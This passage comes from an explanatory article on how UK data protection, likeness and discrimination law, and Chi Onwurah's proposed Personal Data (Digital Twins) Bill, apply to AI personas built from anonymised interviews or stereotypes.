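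The bill has a poor chance of becoming law. Onwurah used the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a proposal, often to draw attention to an issue. On 10 September, the UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) record listed the second reading for 13 November. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks legislation, such bills rarely progress further unless they are high on that day's agenda or nobody objects. Howse (2026), in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*, also considers the bill unlikely to pass without government support. If it passed its second reading, it would still have to go through the committee stage, further votes in the Commons and every stage in the House of Lords.

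### One anonymised interview under all three approaches

Suppose the warehouse worker lives in Leeds and gave her interview to a British university. The university replaced her name with a code and kept the list matching codes to names. It then sent the coded transcript to a company, which uses it to run a text persona called Participant 412. The table also shows what would change if the company cloned her voice or she died.

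| Situation | Data protection | Likeness laws | Onwurah's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| University holds the transcript and the list | Applies | Don't apply | Research exemption is likely if it runs a persona |
| Company holds only the coded transcript | Applies if the company can reasonably identify her | Don't apply | Definition fits, but the bill's scope is uncertain |
| Company adds a clone of her voice | Applies if the voice identifies her | Could apply in Tennessee | Definition fits |
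| She dies | No longer protects her | Tennessee's rights would pass to heirs | Exemption planned |

The uncertainty in the second row comes from the bill's long title, which formally states what it covers. According to the UK Parliament, this is software that uses or holds personal data for "modelling the preferences or behaviours of a person". If the company can't identify her, it can argue that it holds no personal data and that the bill therefore doesn't apply to it, even though the persona fits the definition of a digital twin. Parliament could close this gap by protecting anyone whose answers are used to model them individually, whether or not the builder knows who they are.

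Removing her name protects her from exposure but may also remove her legal control over the persona. She could still ask the university to delete her transcript, and the university's contract with the company might require the company to delete it too. But she is not a party to that contract, so unless it gives her rights, she would depend on the university to enforce it.

Her position would change if a client of the company recognised her. For example, if her employer were a client, realised who Participant 412 was and asked the persona about her health, it would be collecting health data about an identifiable employee. If she found out, she could complain to the regulator or sue.

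### Stereotyped groups and the missing claimant

The law gives much less protection to people misrepresented by a stereotype. A company can create a simulated blind man from a one-line instruction, without using anyone's interview. If the persona talks only about missing sunsets, it misrepresents blind people, but it contains no one's personal data and copies no one's likeness. Onwurah's definition wouldn't cover it either, because it doesn't represent an individual. Bonagiri and colleagues point to a related loophole, in which an institution says it has modelled only "patients like Diego" and then uses the result as evidence about Diego himself. In that case, Diego could at least argue that the result had become information about him.

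Allowing organisations to sue on behalf of many people doesn't solve the problem. The GDPR lets non-profit bodies bring claims for people whose data has been misused, but these claims still depend on each person's own rights. English defamation law has a similar limit. In a 1944 case, the House of Lords held that a member of a group can't sue over an insult to the group unless readers would take it to refer to that member.

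Discrimination law is more promising, although it usually applies to what an organisation does with a persona's answers. If a bank relied on simulated customers when it decided to close its telephone line, a blind customer who couldn't use the app might be able to challenge the closure without proving that the personas were biased. But someone has to suffer the disadvantage before suing, and an inaccurate market report may influence dozens of products without giving any one person a clear case.

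Public bodies in Great Britain have a duty to consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes, ages and other protected characteristics. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. Ed Bridges, who brought the case, did not have to prove that the software had misidentified him. A council that relied on simulated tenants without checking how well they represented disabled or Black tenants might face a similar challenge. A private company would not, because the duty applies only to public functions.

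The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both Houses of Parliament, found that the risks are especially acute for already minoritised groups. It describes the law as "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating regulation and some people unable to obtain redress. It also criticises developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A council or bank that uses a stereotyped persona could therefore be held liable for a fault that only the model's developer could have found or corrected.
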